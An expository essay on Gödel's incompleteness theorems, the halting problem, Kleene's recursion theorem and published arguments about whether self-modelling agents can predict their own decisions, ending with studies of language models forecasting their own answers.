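# Gödel's theorems, the halting problem and the limits of predicting agents that model themselves

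## What the theorems say, and what a self-modelling agent is

Gödel's incompleteness theorems and the undecidability of the halting problem are results in mathematical logic from the 1930s. The incompleteness theorems concern what a system of axioms can prove, and the halting problem concerns what one computer program can determine about another. Writers also cite both results outside mathematics, for example when discussing whether an agent that holds a description of itself can predict what it will do.

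An agent that uses a description of itself in this way is a self-modelling agent. People do this roughly, as when someone sets two alarm clocks because she knows she will switch off the first. A program that contains its own source code can reason from an exact description of itself, which is the kind the theorems are about.

Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, collect remarks on the halting problem by well-known writers, and two of these are pessimistic about introspection. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes the proof as a formal version of an old argument that with perfect introspection you could find out what you were going to do in ten seconds' time, and then do something else. Douglas Hofstadter writes that the idea of fully fathoming even oneself soon leads to absurdity and paradox, and he places this thought at the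 centre of Turing's work. Aaronson's argument needs an agent that learns the forecast and is free to defy it, while Hofstadter's would apply even to an agent with no wish to defy anything. The theorems support something close to Aaronson's version. If "fathoming" oneself means holding a complete description of oneself, they count against Hofstadter's, because a program can hold a complete description of itself.

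### The halting problem

A program is a finite list of instructions, and its input is the data it starts from. Since a program is a piece of text, it can be the input to another program or to itself. For example, a word-counting program can count its own words. A program halts on an input if it stops after finitely many steps.

It is often obvious whether a program will halt. For example, a program that counts down from its input to zero halts. It is harder to tell for a program that takes a number and searches for a larger pair of twin primes (primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13), stopping when it finds one. This program halts on every input only if there are infinitely many such pairs, and nobody knows whether there are.

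The halting problem is the task of telling, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops. A procedure that did this would be a universal decider: one procedure that answers correctly for every program. No program is a universal decider for halting, and the proof takes a few lines. Suppose that somebody has written HALTS(p, x), which always finishes and always returns the right answer, yes or no, to the question whether program p halts on input x. Then anybody can write this:

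```
CONTRARY(p):
    if HALTS(p, p) = yes:
        loop forever
    else:
        stop
```

When CONTRARY runs on its own text, HALTS is wrong whichever answer it returns. If HALTS(CONTRARY, CONTRARY) returns yes, CONTRARY enters the loop and never stops. If it returns no, CONTRARY reaches its last line and stops. Any programming language can express the rest of CONTRARY, a loop and a stop, so the assumption that HALTS exists must be false.

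This is a diagonal argument, a proof that builds a case that runs the supposed universal procedure on its own description and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts. The name comes from a table that lists all programs down the side and the same programs, as inputs, along the top, with each cell showing whether that run halts. CONTRARY differs from every program in the table at the diagonal cell, where that program runs on its own text. It therefore matches no row, which is a contradiction because every program has a row.

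The result does not depend on the programming language. Gödel, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proposed an exact definition of what a mechanical procedure can compute, and the definitions proved equivalent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*.

Turing's 1936 paper, *On Computable Numbers*, does not contain the proof that the halting problem is undecidable, though textbooks usually credit it. Turing designed his machines to run for ever, writing out the digits of a real number, and he called a machine "circular" if it writes only finitely many digits. He proved that no machine can determine which machines are circular, and then that no machine can determine whether a given machine will ever print a given symbol. Hamkins and Nenu point out that the paper does not contain the word "halt". They find the familiar self-referential argument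 in a 1952 book by Stephen Kleene and the name "halting problem" in a 1958 book by Martin Davis. According to *On Turing machines* (2022), Christopher Strachey claimed in a 1965 letter that Turing had told him of a proof for halting itself. Hamkins and Nenu conclude that Turing "essentially proved" the result. The modern theorem is a very small step from his theorem about printing, because anyone can turn a halting question into a printing question by making the program print a special symbol just before it stops.

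Henry Rice proved in 1953 that the limit on deciding whether programs halt extends to nearly every question about what a program computes. Rice's theorem concerns properties that depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. If at least one program has such a property and at least one lacks it, no program can decide, for every program, whether it has the property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* gives as examples whether a program always returns an output and whether it correctly computes addition.

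The proof turns a halting question into a question about the property. Suppose that a program that never outputs anything lacks the property (if it has the property, argue about the opposite property instead), and pick some program A that has it. Given any program x, write a new program that first runs x on its own text and then behaves like A. If x halts on its own text, the new program computes exactly what A computes, so it has the property. If x does not halt, the new program never outputs anything, so it lacks the property. A method for deciding the property would therefore also decide whether x halts on its own text, which the diagonal argument has shown to be impossible.

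Rice's theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as how many lines it has. It also does not apply to whether a program stops within a thousand steps, because that depends on how the program works as well as on its results. We can decide whether it does by running it for a thousand steps.

### The incompleteness theorems and their hypotheses

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference. It is consistent if there is no sentence that it both proves and refutes (to refute a sentence is to prove its negation), and complete if it proves or refutes every sentence of its language. In the form that J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, Gödel's first incompleteness theorem has three hypotheses about a system F:

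- A mechanical procedure can check whether a sentence is an axiom of F and whether a sequence of sentences is a proof in F.
- F contains a modest amount of arithmetic. Robinson arithmetic is enough: seven axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication. F may also speak of something else entirely, such as sets, provided that one can translate this arithmetic into it.
- F is consistent.

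The conclusion is that some sentence of arithmetic is neither provable nor refutable in F.

The theorem is closely related to the halting problem. Suppose that F satisfies the hypotheses and is also complete. The claim that program p halts on input x translates into a sentence of arithmetic. A program could try to decide whether that sentence is true by generating every possible proof in order of length, checking each one, and stopping at the first that proves either the sentence or its negation. Because F is complete, the search always ends. It would therefore decide halting for every program and input, which no program can do, so F is not complete. This argument also requires the search to give true answers. If F is consistent, a proof that p does not halt must be correct, because if p did halt, F could prove that too by setting out the finite run step by step, and F would be inconsistent.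 Trusting a proof that p halts requires a slightly stronger assumption than consistency, called 1-consistency, which says that F proves no false sentence of the form "there is a number such that...", where a mechanical check settles whether any given number fits.

Hamkins and Nenu state the key step for Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers: a program prints a 0 if and only if Peano arithmetic proves that it does. The same reasoning shows that the facts such a system misses are negative ones, since some program runs for ever and the system cannot prove that it does.

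Gödel assigned numbers to formulas and proofs, so that a statement about provability in F became a statement about numbers. He then constructed a sentence G that F proves to be equivalent to the statement that F does not prove G. If F proved G, it would also prove that G is provable, and hence that G is false, so F would be inconsistent. If F refuted G, it would prove that a proof of G exists while also proving, for each number, that the number does not encode such a proof. This would violate 1-consistency. Gödel assumed ω-consistency, which is a stronger condition. Rosser reduced the requirement to plain consistency by using a modified sentence about whether a proof of that sentence comes before any refutation of it in the list of proofs.

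The second incompleteness theorem concerns the sentence that expresses F's consistency, which amounts to "no number encodes a proof in F that 0 = 1". F does not prove this sentence if F is consistent, has checkable proofs and contains somewhat more arithmetic than the first theorem requires. The standard proofs require something like primitive recursive arithmetic, which adds definitions for a large family of computable functions and a limited form of mathematical induction. This is enough to formalize the first half of Gödel's argument within F, so F proves "if F is consistent, then G". If F also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which the first theorem shows is impossible for a consistent F.

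The consistency sentence must also define "provable" in a suitable way, a hypothesis that informal accounts tend to omit. The usual requirements are that if F proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable; that F can prove this fact about itself; and that F can prove that whatever follows from provable sentences by ordinary inference is also provable. (The same requirements yield Löb's theorem: if a system proves "if S is provable, then S is true", it already proves S.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that with Rosser's unusual definition of provability, F can prove a sentence that looks like a statement of its own consistency.

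Popular summaries are less precise, and the differences matter when applying the theorems to an agent. Wolchover (2026), in *What Do Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?*, writes that no formal system of mathematics can ever be complete. She has in mind a system from which everything is supposed to follow, but the claim is false for formal systems in general. The arithmetic of addition without multiplication is complete, and Tarski showed that the elementary theories of the real numbers and Euclidean geometry are too. Bischoff (2026), in *How the mathematician Gödel proved that not everything can be proven*, mentions strength and consistency but omits the requirement that the axioms be checkable. The theorem fails without it. A system that takes every true sentence of arithmetic as an axiom is strong, consistent and complete, though useless in practice because no program can recognise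 its axioms. Anyone who claims that Gödel's theorem limits a mind therefore has to say which system with checkable proofs the mind corresponds to, and why that system is consistent.

Provability is always relative to a system, and a sentence that one system leaves open can be proved in another that adopts it as an axiom. So the first theorem also doesn't show that some truths are unprovable in every system. Some truths of arithmetic, however, can't be proved even from the standard axioms of set theory, which are more than enough for all ordinary mathematics. To prove them, mathematicians would have to go beyond the methods they now accept without argument.

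Logicians use "undecidable" in two ways, which adds to the confusion. A sentence is undecidable in a given system if the system neither proves nor refutes it. A problem, such as the halting problem, is undecidable if no single program answers every instance correctly. Whether one particular program halts on one particular input is never undecidable in this second sense.

### Programs that contain their own source

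CONTRARY received its own text from outside, as an input. Could a program obtain its text without help? It might seem not, since a program that contains a complete copy of itself would have to contain a copy of the copy, and so on. Yet such programs exist. This one, in the language Python, comes from a set of course notes called *Recursion Theorem*:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

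The program prints its own two lines. The first line stores a template with a gap in it, marked %r. The second fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template and prints the result. (The \n stands for a line break, and the doubled percent sign becomes a single one when Python fills the gap.) The program uses the template once as instructions and once as data, which stops the regress. Programmers call such a program a quine. *Quine Programs* sets out the rules, under which a quine must compute its own source and may not simply open the file in which it is stored.

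Printing is only the simplest use for the copy. A small change makes the program store its source under the name "me" and then calculate with it:

```
s = 's = %r\nme = s %% s\nprint(len(me))'
me = s % s
print(len(me))
```

This program prints 67, the number of characters in its own source. The last line could instead do anything else that a program can do with text, including running it.

Kleene's recursion theorem, from 1938, generalizes the trick. In its most usable form, it lets a programmer write "let me be my own source code" at the top of any program. More precisely, for every program that takes two inputs, there is a program n that does with input y whatever the original does with inputs n and y. In Kleene's own formulation, for any computable procedure f that takes a program and always returns a program, there is a program n such that n and f(n) give the same results on every input.

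To prove this, for any program x, let b(x) be the program that, on input y, runs x on x's own text, treats the output as a program, and runs that program on y. Given x, b(x) can be written down mechanically. Let k be a program that takes x and returns f(b(x)), and let n be b(k). On input y, n first runs k on k, which yields f(b(k)), or f(n). It then runs f(n) on y, so n behaves as f(n) does.

The logician Robert Soare, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has described this proof as "best visualized as a diagonal argument that fails". One can think of f as an attempt to change the behaviour of every program at once, but at least one program's behaviour always stays the same. If HALTS existed, f could turn every program into one that halts exactly where the original does not. That would change every program's behaviour, which is impossible, so this is a second proof that HALTS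 does not exist.

The recursion theorem also shows where the impossibility lies. It lets us rewrite CONTRARY as a program that needs no input. The program obtains its own source, calls HALTS on it, and does the opposite. The theorem supplies the source and doing the opposite takes one line, so HALTS is the only missing part. Fenner (2024), in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*, remarks that a machine's ability to refer to itself has much wider applications than the undecidability proof. In one simple example, a program computes factorials by fetching its own source and running it on the next smaller number until it reaches zero. A self-modelling agent is therefore possible in the strict sense that it can hold its entire description and compute with it. Whether it can reach a particular conclusion about its own behaviour, and reach it in time, depends on the conclusion and on the agent.

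### How far the theorems reach

The halting theorem rules out a program that decides, for every program and input, whether the program halts. Yet for any one program and input, either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives the correct answer. We may not know which, but no theorem implies that we can never find out.

Computer scientists argued over this point in print in 1965. Strachey's letter to *The Computer Journal* gave a three-line program that loops if a function T classifies it as terminating, and stops otherwise. He concluded that T cannot exist. H. G. ApSimon replied that T plainly exists, because every program either terminates or does not, so T has a definite value for each, known or unknown. egdaylight, who recounts the exchange, sides with ApSimon and says Strachey should have concluded that T is not computable, meaning that no single program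 can give T's value for every program.

We can still predict what the program that defeats a given decider will do. Suppose a program H tries to predict halting and never gives a false answer, though it may run for ever on some inputs. We can build CONTRARY with H in place of HALTS. If H answered yes or no about CONTRARY run on its own text, the answer would be false. H therefore never answers, and CONTRARY, which waits for H's answer, never halts. This proves a correct prediction about a case on which H fails, and we can add that prediction to H as a special case. The improved H will have a new CONTRARY of its own, so no number of patches produces a universal decider, but each patch adds a correct answer.

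The halting problem is also asymmetric. Running a program that halts will eventually show that it halts, but running one that never halts shows only that it has not stopped yet. No general method can confirm non-halting, because running the program alongside that method and waiting for either to finish would give a universal decider, which cannot exist. Being able to confirm halting is of limited use to an agent that wants to predict its own behaviour, because the confirmation comes only after the run has ended.

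All of this assumes unlimited memory. *Computability theory* (Mundici and Sieg, 1998) describes the notions behind the undecidability results as idealised, because they place no limit on the time or space a calculation may use. A physical computer has a fixed number of memory cells and so a fixed number of possible states. Without new input, it must either stop or return to an earlier state and then repeat itself forever. An observer with enough memory and time can therefore always find out which. The number of states grows exponentially with the memory, so the check may be impractical, but the halting theorem does not rule it out.

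### Four questions to ask of any claimed limit

Claims that some agent "cannot in principle" predict itself, or another agent, usually leave several conditions unstated. Four questions bring them out.

1. Who predicts whom? An agent may predict itself, an outside observer may predict an agent from a distance, or two agents may each try to predict the other. CONTRARY defeats the predictor inside it. An observer who knows that predictor well may find CONTRARY easy to predict.

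2. Does the predicted agent learn the prediction? The diagonal argument depends on it, because CONTRARY can do the opposite only of an answer that it receives. If a forecast stays in a sealed envelope, the agent cannot use it to prove the forecaster wrong, and any remaining difficulty must come from somewhere else.

3. Is there a deadline? The halting theorem sets none. HALTS could take a billion years over each answer, so long as it finished, and would still be impossible. An agent that must know its action before it acts does face a deadline, and it can miss that deadline even when its behaviour is perfectly computable. A claim about speed needs an argument about speed, and undecidability does not provide one.

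4. Are errors or "don't know" allowed? The theorem concerns a procedure that must answer yes or no and be right every time. Drop either demand and the impossibility goes. A program that always returns "don't know" is never wrong, and useless, but there is a great deal of room between that and a universal decider, and working termination checkers occupy some of it. What matters then is how often the procedure answers, and how often it is right on the programs that people actually give it.

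## Predicting your own decision by simulating yourself

The most direct way for a program to predict its own decision is to run its own source code on the coming input and look at the result. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that the program can obtain its source. In the simplest version, RUN(p, x) runs program p on input x and returns the output:

```
DECIDE(x):
    me = my own source
    forecast = RUN(me, x)
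    choose Yes or No
```

This program never chooses anything, because RUN starts a copy of DECIDE on x, that copy starts another, and no copy reaches the last line. The factorial program avoids this regress because each copy works on a smaller number, but every copy of DECIDE works on the same x.

The cure is to leave the forecasting out of the part that the agent simulates. Put the choosing into a program of its own, CHOOSE, and run it twice:

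```
DECIDE(x):
    forecast = RUN(CHOOSE, x)
    write the forecast down
    answer CHOOSE(x)
```

If CHOOSE finishes and does not read what DECIDE recorded, the forecast is always right, but making it delays the answer. Suppose CHOOSE takes ten seconds on its own and thirty inside RUN, since running one program inside another usually slows it down. The forecast then arrives after thirty seconds and the answer after forty, whereas an agent that skipped the forecast would have answered after ten. Even if RUN caused no slowdown, the agent would know its answer before giving it only because it had delayed giving it.

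A full simulation is therefore accurate but no quicker than deciding. To know its decision sooner, the agent needs a shortcut that finds what CHOOSE will return in fewer steps than running CHOOSE takes. Several writers have argued that no such shortcut exists, or that self-prediction fails for a deeper reason.

### Popper's arguments from self-description and from Gödel

Karl Popper argued in 1950 that no predictor can fully predict its own future, even in a world that obeys classical physics. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, identify three arguments. One is that a physical predictor cannot describe its own activity of describing, and another is that it cannot contain enough information about itself to predict itself accurately. Rummens and Cuypers class these two as limits on what a predictor can know, and set them aside because their question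 is about predictors with unlimited capacity.

The recursion theorem answers both arguments for source code. The arguments are stronger against a machine that tries to record its entire physical state, because the record takes up memory that is part of that state. A machine with a million memory cells cannot in general keep a cell-by-cell copy of all of them and still have cells left to calculate with. But to predict a decision, an agent seldom needs more than a copy of CHOOSE and the data it will use.

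Popper's remaining argument uses Gödel's second theorem. Imagine a computer that answers questions from the information it holds. At time t it has to predict whether, at a later time, it will be able to answer whether the information it then holds is consistent. Gödel's theorem implies that a consistent system of the relevant kind cannot prove its own consistency. Popper suggested that the computer therefore cannot make this prediction either, although the prediction is about a physical event, what the computer will do.

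Suppose that the computer accepts only what its formal system F proves, and that F is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, the computer will never prove F consistent. It also cannot prove that it never will, because an inconsistent system proves every sentence, so a proof that F leaves even one sentence unproved would also prove F consistent. This difficulty arises because the prediction covers all future time. If the prediction concerns a fixed later time, the computer can run its own search for that many steps and see whether a proof appears. That may take too long to be useful, but Gödel's theorem doesn't rule it out.

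Rummens and Cuypers instead object that a predictor of physical events has no reason to take up a mathematical question. One can build a better predictor that returns an error message when asked such a question, and the message is a physical event that it can predict at time t. The example therefore defeats only predictors that try to answer the question. Rummens and Cuypers add that Popper seems to have admitted that his arguments were not fully convincing. Takács nonetheless revives the conclusion in an article on free will, tracing the argument to Popper and Gödel. He calls a physical agent's prediction of itself "objectively impossible", but the Gödel argument is too weak to support that claim.

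### The halting problem applied to deciders

Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, starts from the halting problem instead. He defines a decider as anything that takes in the information it needs for a yes-or-no decision, works out the answer and outputs it, as a thermostat does. He assumes that a Turing machine could in principle simulate any decider that obeys the known laws of physics. This lets him number the deciders and the problems, and write d(k) for decider d's answer to problem k.

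His first result is that no program can compute the function f that gives every decider's answer to every problem. The value f(d, k) is decider d's answer to problem k, Yes or No, or F (for "fail") if d never answers. If a program could compute f, we could find out whether a given program halts on a given input by treating the given program as a decider and checking whether the value of f is F.

Lloyd writes that we can still predict what some deciders will do all the time, and what all deciders will do some of the time, but not every decision all the time. He also concludes that a decider that can take a description of itself or another decider as a second input must sometimes fail to answer questions about its own future decisions. This is right for an agent that can run any program it is given, because asking whether the agent ever reaches an answer is then the same as asking whether that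 program halts. No method, including any the agent itself might use, can settle that for every program.

All of this depends on the value F, and so on deciders that may think for ever. Decisions usually have a deadline. Lloyd notices this himself, and says that the uncomputability disappears if silence at the deadline counts as No. Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, makes the same distinction for physical systems. His example is a simulation of an immortal man to find out whether he will ever say the word "abibliophobia". The simulation can run for ever without settling that, but it does settle whether he will say it this week. (Syrakos separately maintains that no physical system can predict itself perfectly.)

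### The same argument with a deadline

Lloyd's second result is about speed, so it is more relevant than the first to an agent that wants to know its decision in advance. Each decider has T steps to answer, where T may grow with the length of the decider's description and of the problem, and failing to answer in time counts as No. The function f can now be computed by running d on k for T steps and checking the answer, but Lloyd argues that no program can always find the value within T steps.

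The argument is easiest to follow on a table. Here are four deciders and four problems, with invented answers.

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **Yes** | No | No | Yes |
| Decider 2 | No | **No** (silent) | Yes | No |
| Decider 3 | Yes | Yes | **Yes** | Yes |
| Decider 4 | No | Yes | No | **No** |

Suppose a method M fills in any cell correctly within that cell's deadline. We can then write a new program that, given problem k, uses M to find decider k's answer to problem k and gives the opposite answer. On the first four problems it answers No, Yes, No, Yes. Its answer differs from decider 1's on problem 1, from decider 2's on problem 2, and so on down the diagonal, so it is none of these four deciders.

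Since M always finishes in time, the new program does too. (Reversing the answer takes an extra step or so, which an exact proof has to allow for.) The new program is therefore a decider that meets the deadline, so it has a row in the full table. Suppose it is decider 5. On problem 5, it runs M to predict decider 5's answer, then gives the opposite answer. M's forecast for that cell is then wrong, which contradicts the assumption that M is always right. So any method that is always right must sometimes miss the deadline.

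Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns introduced this kind of argument in 1965. It underlies the time hierarchy theorems, which show that programs can solve some problems with more time that they cannot solve with less. The extra time need not be enormous. According to Lloyd, they showed that a program can compute the reversed diagonal in time proportional to T².

Like CONTRARY, decider 5 is easy for an outsider to predict. If M is always right but sometimes slow, decider 5 waits for M's forecast until the deadline passes, and giving no answer counts as No. So an outsider can quickly and correctly forecast No even for the cell on which M is too slow.

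The theorem is also about steps rather than seconds, so a fast computer can take more steps than a slow brain and still finish first. Lloyd imagines a computer that simulates a person's brain faster than the brain works and presents her with her decision before she reaches it. He also allows that a neuroscientist monitoring her neural signals might predict the decision before she knows it.

### From "no general method" to "no decider"

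Lloyd concludes that an individual decider "can not know beforehand what her decision will be" without in effect simulating her entire decision process, and that this is why most people believe they have free will.

The theorem doesn't support this step. It shows that for every general method there is some decider on which the method is slow, but the conclusion is that for a given decider, every method is slow. Similarly, every key can fail to open some lock without there being a lock that resists every key. In one place Lloyd also writes that predicting our decisions takes *on average* at least as much effort as making them. The diagonal argument doesn't support this either, because it produces a bad case for each method without showing that bad cases are common.

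A very simple program is enough to refute the inference:

```
count from 1 to 1,000,000,000
print No
```

This program is a decider in Lloyd's sense, and anyone who reads it knows its answer a billion steps early. The program can also predict its answer that early, without simulating the count. A few extra lines at the top can fetch the program's source, check that the rest consists only of a count and a final "print No", and record the forecast "I will print No". The program then counts to a billion and prints No, as predicted.

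A shortcut can exist even when the long work determines the answer. This addresses the objection that the counting doesn't affect the answer because the program had made its decision before it started. For example, a program might add up all the whole numbers from 1 to a billion, one at a time, and print Yes if the total is even. A formula from school algebra gives the total in a few steps as half of 1,000,000,000 × 1,000,000,001, which is 500,000,000,500,000,000. This is even, so the program will print Yes.

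Lloyd gives a human example from an earlier book. For years he and his wife went to lunch at Josie's, a restaurant in Santa Fe. He would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then always order the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife knew what he would order because she remembered previous lunches; she didn't need to simulate his brain. He had the same memories, so he could have made the same prediction just as easily, and neither the halting problem nor diagonal arguments prevented him from doing so.

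This affects the "Turing test for free will" that gives the paper its title, in which the subject privately answers four questions: am I a decider; do I decide by reasoning that a computer could in principle simulate; can I model, at least in part, my own behaviour and that of other deciders; and can I predict my own decisions beforehand? Lloyd says that someone who answers Yes to the first three and No to the last is likely to believe that she has free will, and that someone who answers Yes to all four is lying. The second claim is fair if the last question is about *all* my decisions, under any circumstances, but an honest person can answer Yes to all four if it is about only some or most of them.

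The theorem does apply to each agent that runs whatever program it is given. Such an agent's problems include every decider's problems, so no method can be faster than the agent on all of them, allowing for the time lost in running one program inside another. But a method can still be faster on a particular problem. If somebody gives the agent the counting program, for example, the answer is obvious at the start. A claim that an agent cannot foresee a particular decision must therefore also assume that the process behind that decision has no shortcut.

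The premise that there is no shortcut is hard to state precisely. For any one program and input, some trivial program prints the right answer, as with halting, so "no shortcut" cannot be a property of a single run. A useful definition must cover many inputs or restrict how the forecaster may arrive at the answer.

### Attempts to rule out shortcuts

Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome much faster than following every step. The orbit of a gas planet is reducible, because astronomers can predict it from Kepler's laws without following the planet's molecules. In 2002 Wolfram wrote that he "strongly" suspected human behaviour is irreducible, and he proposed this as the origin of apparent free will. He did not define irreducibility exactly, but Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye later offered a definition for functions on the whole numbers.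 Roughly, a function is irreducible if every efficient program that computes its value for n must also compute its values for all smaller numbers on the way. It is unclear how many functions satisfy this.

Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, ask what a prediction must contain rather than how fast it is. They imagine a cook, John Smith, who decides each morning what to have for breakfast. Sometimes he thinks of his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. Scientists scan his flat overnight, lock a computer with the scan in a safe, and let it simulate him, and it predicts the omelette. Krumm and Müller argue that whether John is free depends on whether the computer had to reproduce his thoughts about his wife to get the omelette right, not on whether it finished before breakfast or after. A process has *computational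 sourcehood* if, typically, one can reproduce its outputs only by simulating it almost exactly, step by step, however long that takes. This would also rule out any substantial shortcut.

They conjecture that most processes have this property, without assuming that any do, and try to turn the conjecture into a precise statement about universal Turing machines, which can run any program. The obvious version, that every universal machine runs every program step by step, is false. Suppose a program reads an input of n digits, computes the 2ⁿth prime number, and then stops without printing anything. A universal machine can include a rule that recognises this program and stops at once. Adding useless states to the program gives infinitely many such exceptions, all of them more elaborate forms of the counting program.

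Krumm and Müller therefore conjecture only that every universal machine runs a "sufficiently diverse" set of programs step by step, and they leave "sufficiently diverse" undefined. They also need a rule for reading the simulated program's states off the states of the machine that runs it. If the rule can be any computable function, a machine that only counts seconds counts as simulating every program, because the rule can take the number t from the clock and run the program for t steps itself. Limiting the rule to fast calculations does not prevent this. Requiring the rule to be simple would exclude some real simulations, because a universal machine can run a program step by step while keeping nearly all of the program's memory encrypted. They finally propose that the rule should represent similar states by similar states, but they have no general definition of "similar" and leave the conjecture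 unsettled.

The definition of sourcehood is therefore not circular, but it does not yet supply the premise that Lloyd's conclusion requires. Proving the conjecture would show that many programs have no shortcut, but someone would still have to show that John is one of them. He may not be, since his wife, if she were alive, might have guessed from the date that he would choose the omelette.

Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, claims to have proved that for any autonomous agent, some question about its future behaviour is undecidable. Azadi calls an agent autonomous if it keeps an internal state that does not depend only on its current input, if its own internal logic contributes to its actions, and if it can read from and write to its environment. None of these conditions mentions unpredictability, so the definition does not assume the result.

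However, the result does not follow from the definition. A thermostat that remembers how often it has switched the heating on today and skips every tenth time satisfies all three conditions. It has finitely many states, and if we describe the room by finitely many temperatures, anybody can answer any question about the future of the thermostat and the room by running them until they repeat themselves. In the proof, Azadi explains how to build an agent that meets the conditions and can also run any program, using the environment as its memory. This shows only that some autonomous agents are universal computers. Azadi therefore adds the premise that the agent can achieve arbitrary goals. Since those goals can include finishing any computation, this premise, rather than autonomy, gives the agent the power of a universal computer, and the undecidability then follows directly from the halting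 problem. The undecidable question is whether the agent will *ever* reach a certain state, so the result does not rule out predicting what it will decide tomorrow.

Azadi then tries to derive irreducibility from undecidability, but this step has greater difficulties. Azadi assumes that a shortcut exists and uses it to search the agent's future states for one with the property in question. If the property occurs, the search would quickly confirm it. But a contradiction also requires a way to confirm that the property never occurs, which a shortcut doesn't provide. The definition of irreducibility is also flawed. It requires the shortest program that produces a process's output from its input to be about as long as the number of steps the process takes. But the process is itself such a program, and its length is fixed. A process whose number of steps keeps growing with the length of its input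 therefore cannot meet the definition, although irreducibility is supposed to describe such processes.

Elsewhere in the paper, Azadi does assume the result. The definition of "operational closure" includes the condition that no algorithm can predict the system accurately and more efficiently than direct simulation. The paper's version of computational sourcehood requires any accurate predictor to preserve the essential features of the agent's internal organisation. A system that meets these definitions has no shortcut because the definitions rule one out, and it remains to be shown that people, or any other agents, meet them.

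A third attempt, Ganguly's *Dual Computational Horizons* (2025), combines incompleteness with chaos. In a chaotic system, small measurement errors grow exponentially. If the initial error is ε, then after time t the error is at least Cεe^(λt), where C is a constant and λ measures how fast nearby states separate. A forecaster who tolerates errors up to δ must therefore fail by time (1/λ) log(δ/(Cε)). Because this limit grows with the logarithm of the precision, measuring a thousand times more accurately extends it by only about seven days if λ is 1 per day.

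Ganguly's proposition is that a consistent reasoning agent cannot compute its own prediction horizon, the longest time over which its forecasts stay accurate, for arbitrary chaotic environments. The proof is a sketch that appeals to the halting problem and to Gödel's second theorem. Even a completed proof would concern only the agent's forecasts of the world. An agent could be unable to compute its horizon and still know what it is about to do. The proposition has the same general form as Lloyd's theorem. It denies that one calculation gives the horizon for every environment, but an agent could still know the horizon for the environment it lives in. Ganguly does not build the result into the definition of an agent, though the paper does describe the agent's model of itself as necessarily partial. This is true if the model must contain every truth about the agent, but a model that need only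 contain the agent's source code can be complete.

### Deliberation and credence

Some philosophers hold, for reasons unrelated to computation, that an agent cannot predict an act while she is still deliberating about it. Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn argue that a person who is choosing between acts has no credences, or degrees of belief, about which of them she will choose. One argument starts from a standard way to measure someone's credence, which is to find the odds at which she would bet. If someone choosing between tea and coffee is offered good odds on "I will have tea", she can accept the bet and then order tea to win it, so her willingness to bet doesn't show how likely she thought tea was beforehand. James Joyce (the philosopher) and Alan Hájek think that deliberating agents can have such credences. One can reply on their behalf that the example shows only that bets are a poor way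 to measure these credences, which may still exist. This reply seems right insofar as people often have ordinary evidence about their own choices, as Lloyd did when he opened the menu at Josie's. The halting problem doesn't support either side. If Levi and Spohn are right, their thesis applies even to an agent whose decision process has an obvious shortcut, and if they are wrong, an agent with no shortcut can still be 90 per cent confident of what it will do.

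## Testing whether language models can forecast their own answers

Researchers can test self-prediction in language models. A language model is a program that continues a text, called the prompt, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers ask the model how it would answer a prompt, then give it the same prompt in a separate conversation and compare the answer with the forecast. The model does not see its forecast when it answers, so it cannot deliberately contradict it.

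In most experiments, the model forecasts only a property of its answer, such as the second word. Models trained on similar text give similar answers, so a model could score well by guessing how models in general would answer, without using any information about itself. As a control, researchers train a second model on records of the first model's answers and ask it to forecast the first. If the first model forecasts itself better, it may have privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outsider cannot get from its behaviour.

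Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, ran this experiment on models they had fine-tuned, or trained further on new examples. Meta's Llama 70B forecast its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a more capable model, was correct 31.8 per cent of the time when forecasting Llama's behaviour. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4o's accuracy in forecasting its own behaviour from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent.

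The models had to make each forecast without writing out any reasoning. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model works out internally what it would answer and then derives the property from that answer, much as DECIDE ran CHOOSE. They call this self-simulation. The forecasts failed when the answers were long. Self-prediction also had no advantage in tests of sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's opinion, where the two accuracies were 74.5 and 76.5 per cent.

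### Privileged access or resemblance

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that two models with different training may differ so much that each forecasts itself better than it forecasts the other, even without introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a later study that supports this objection. In that study, models were better at forecasting models more similar to themselves, and they had no advantage in forecasting themselves beyond what this similarity would explain. This matters a great deal for whether models introspect but less for prediction, because a model's forecasts of itself can be accurate even if they rely only on resemblance.

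The best recent evidence for privileged access comes from models' explanations of their own behaviour. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), outside models tried to predict a model's behaviour using either its own explanations or those of models from other families. The model's own explanations helped more, even when the other explainers were stronger. Some of this advantage could come from the model's access to its own written reasoning, but the advantage also appeared in Gemma 3, which produces no such reasoning. The objection about resemblance still applies, though, because the other explainers came from different families.

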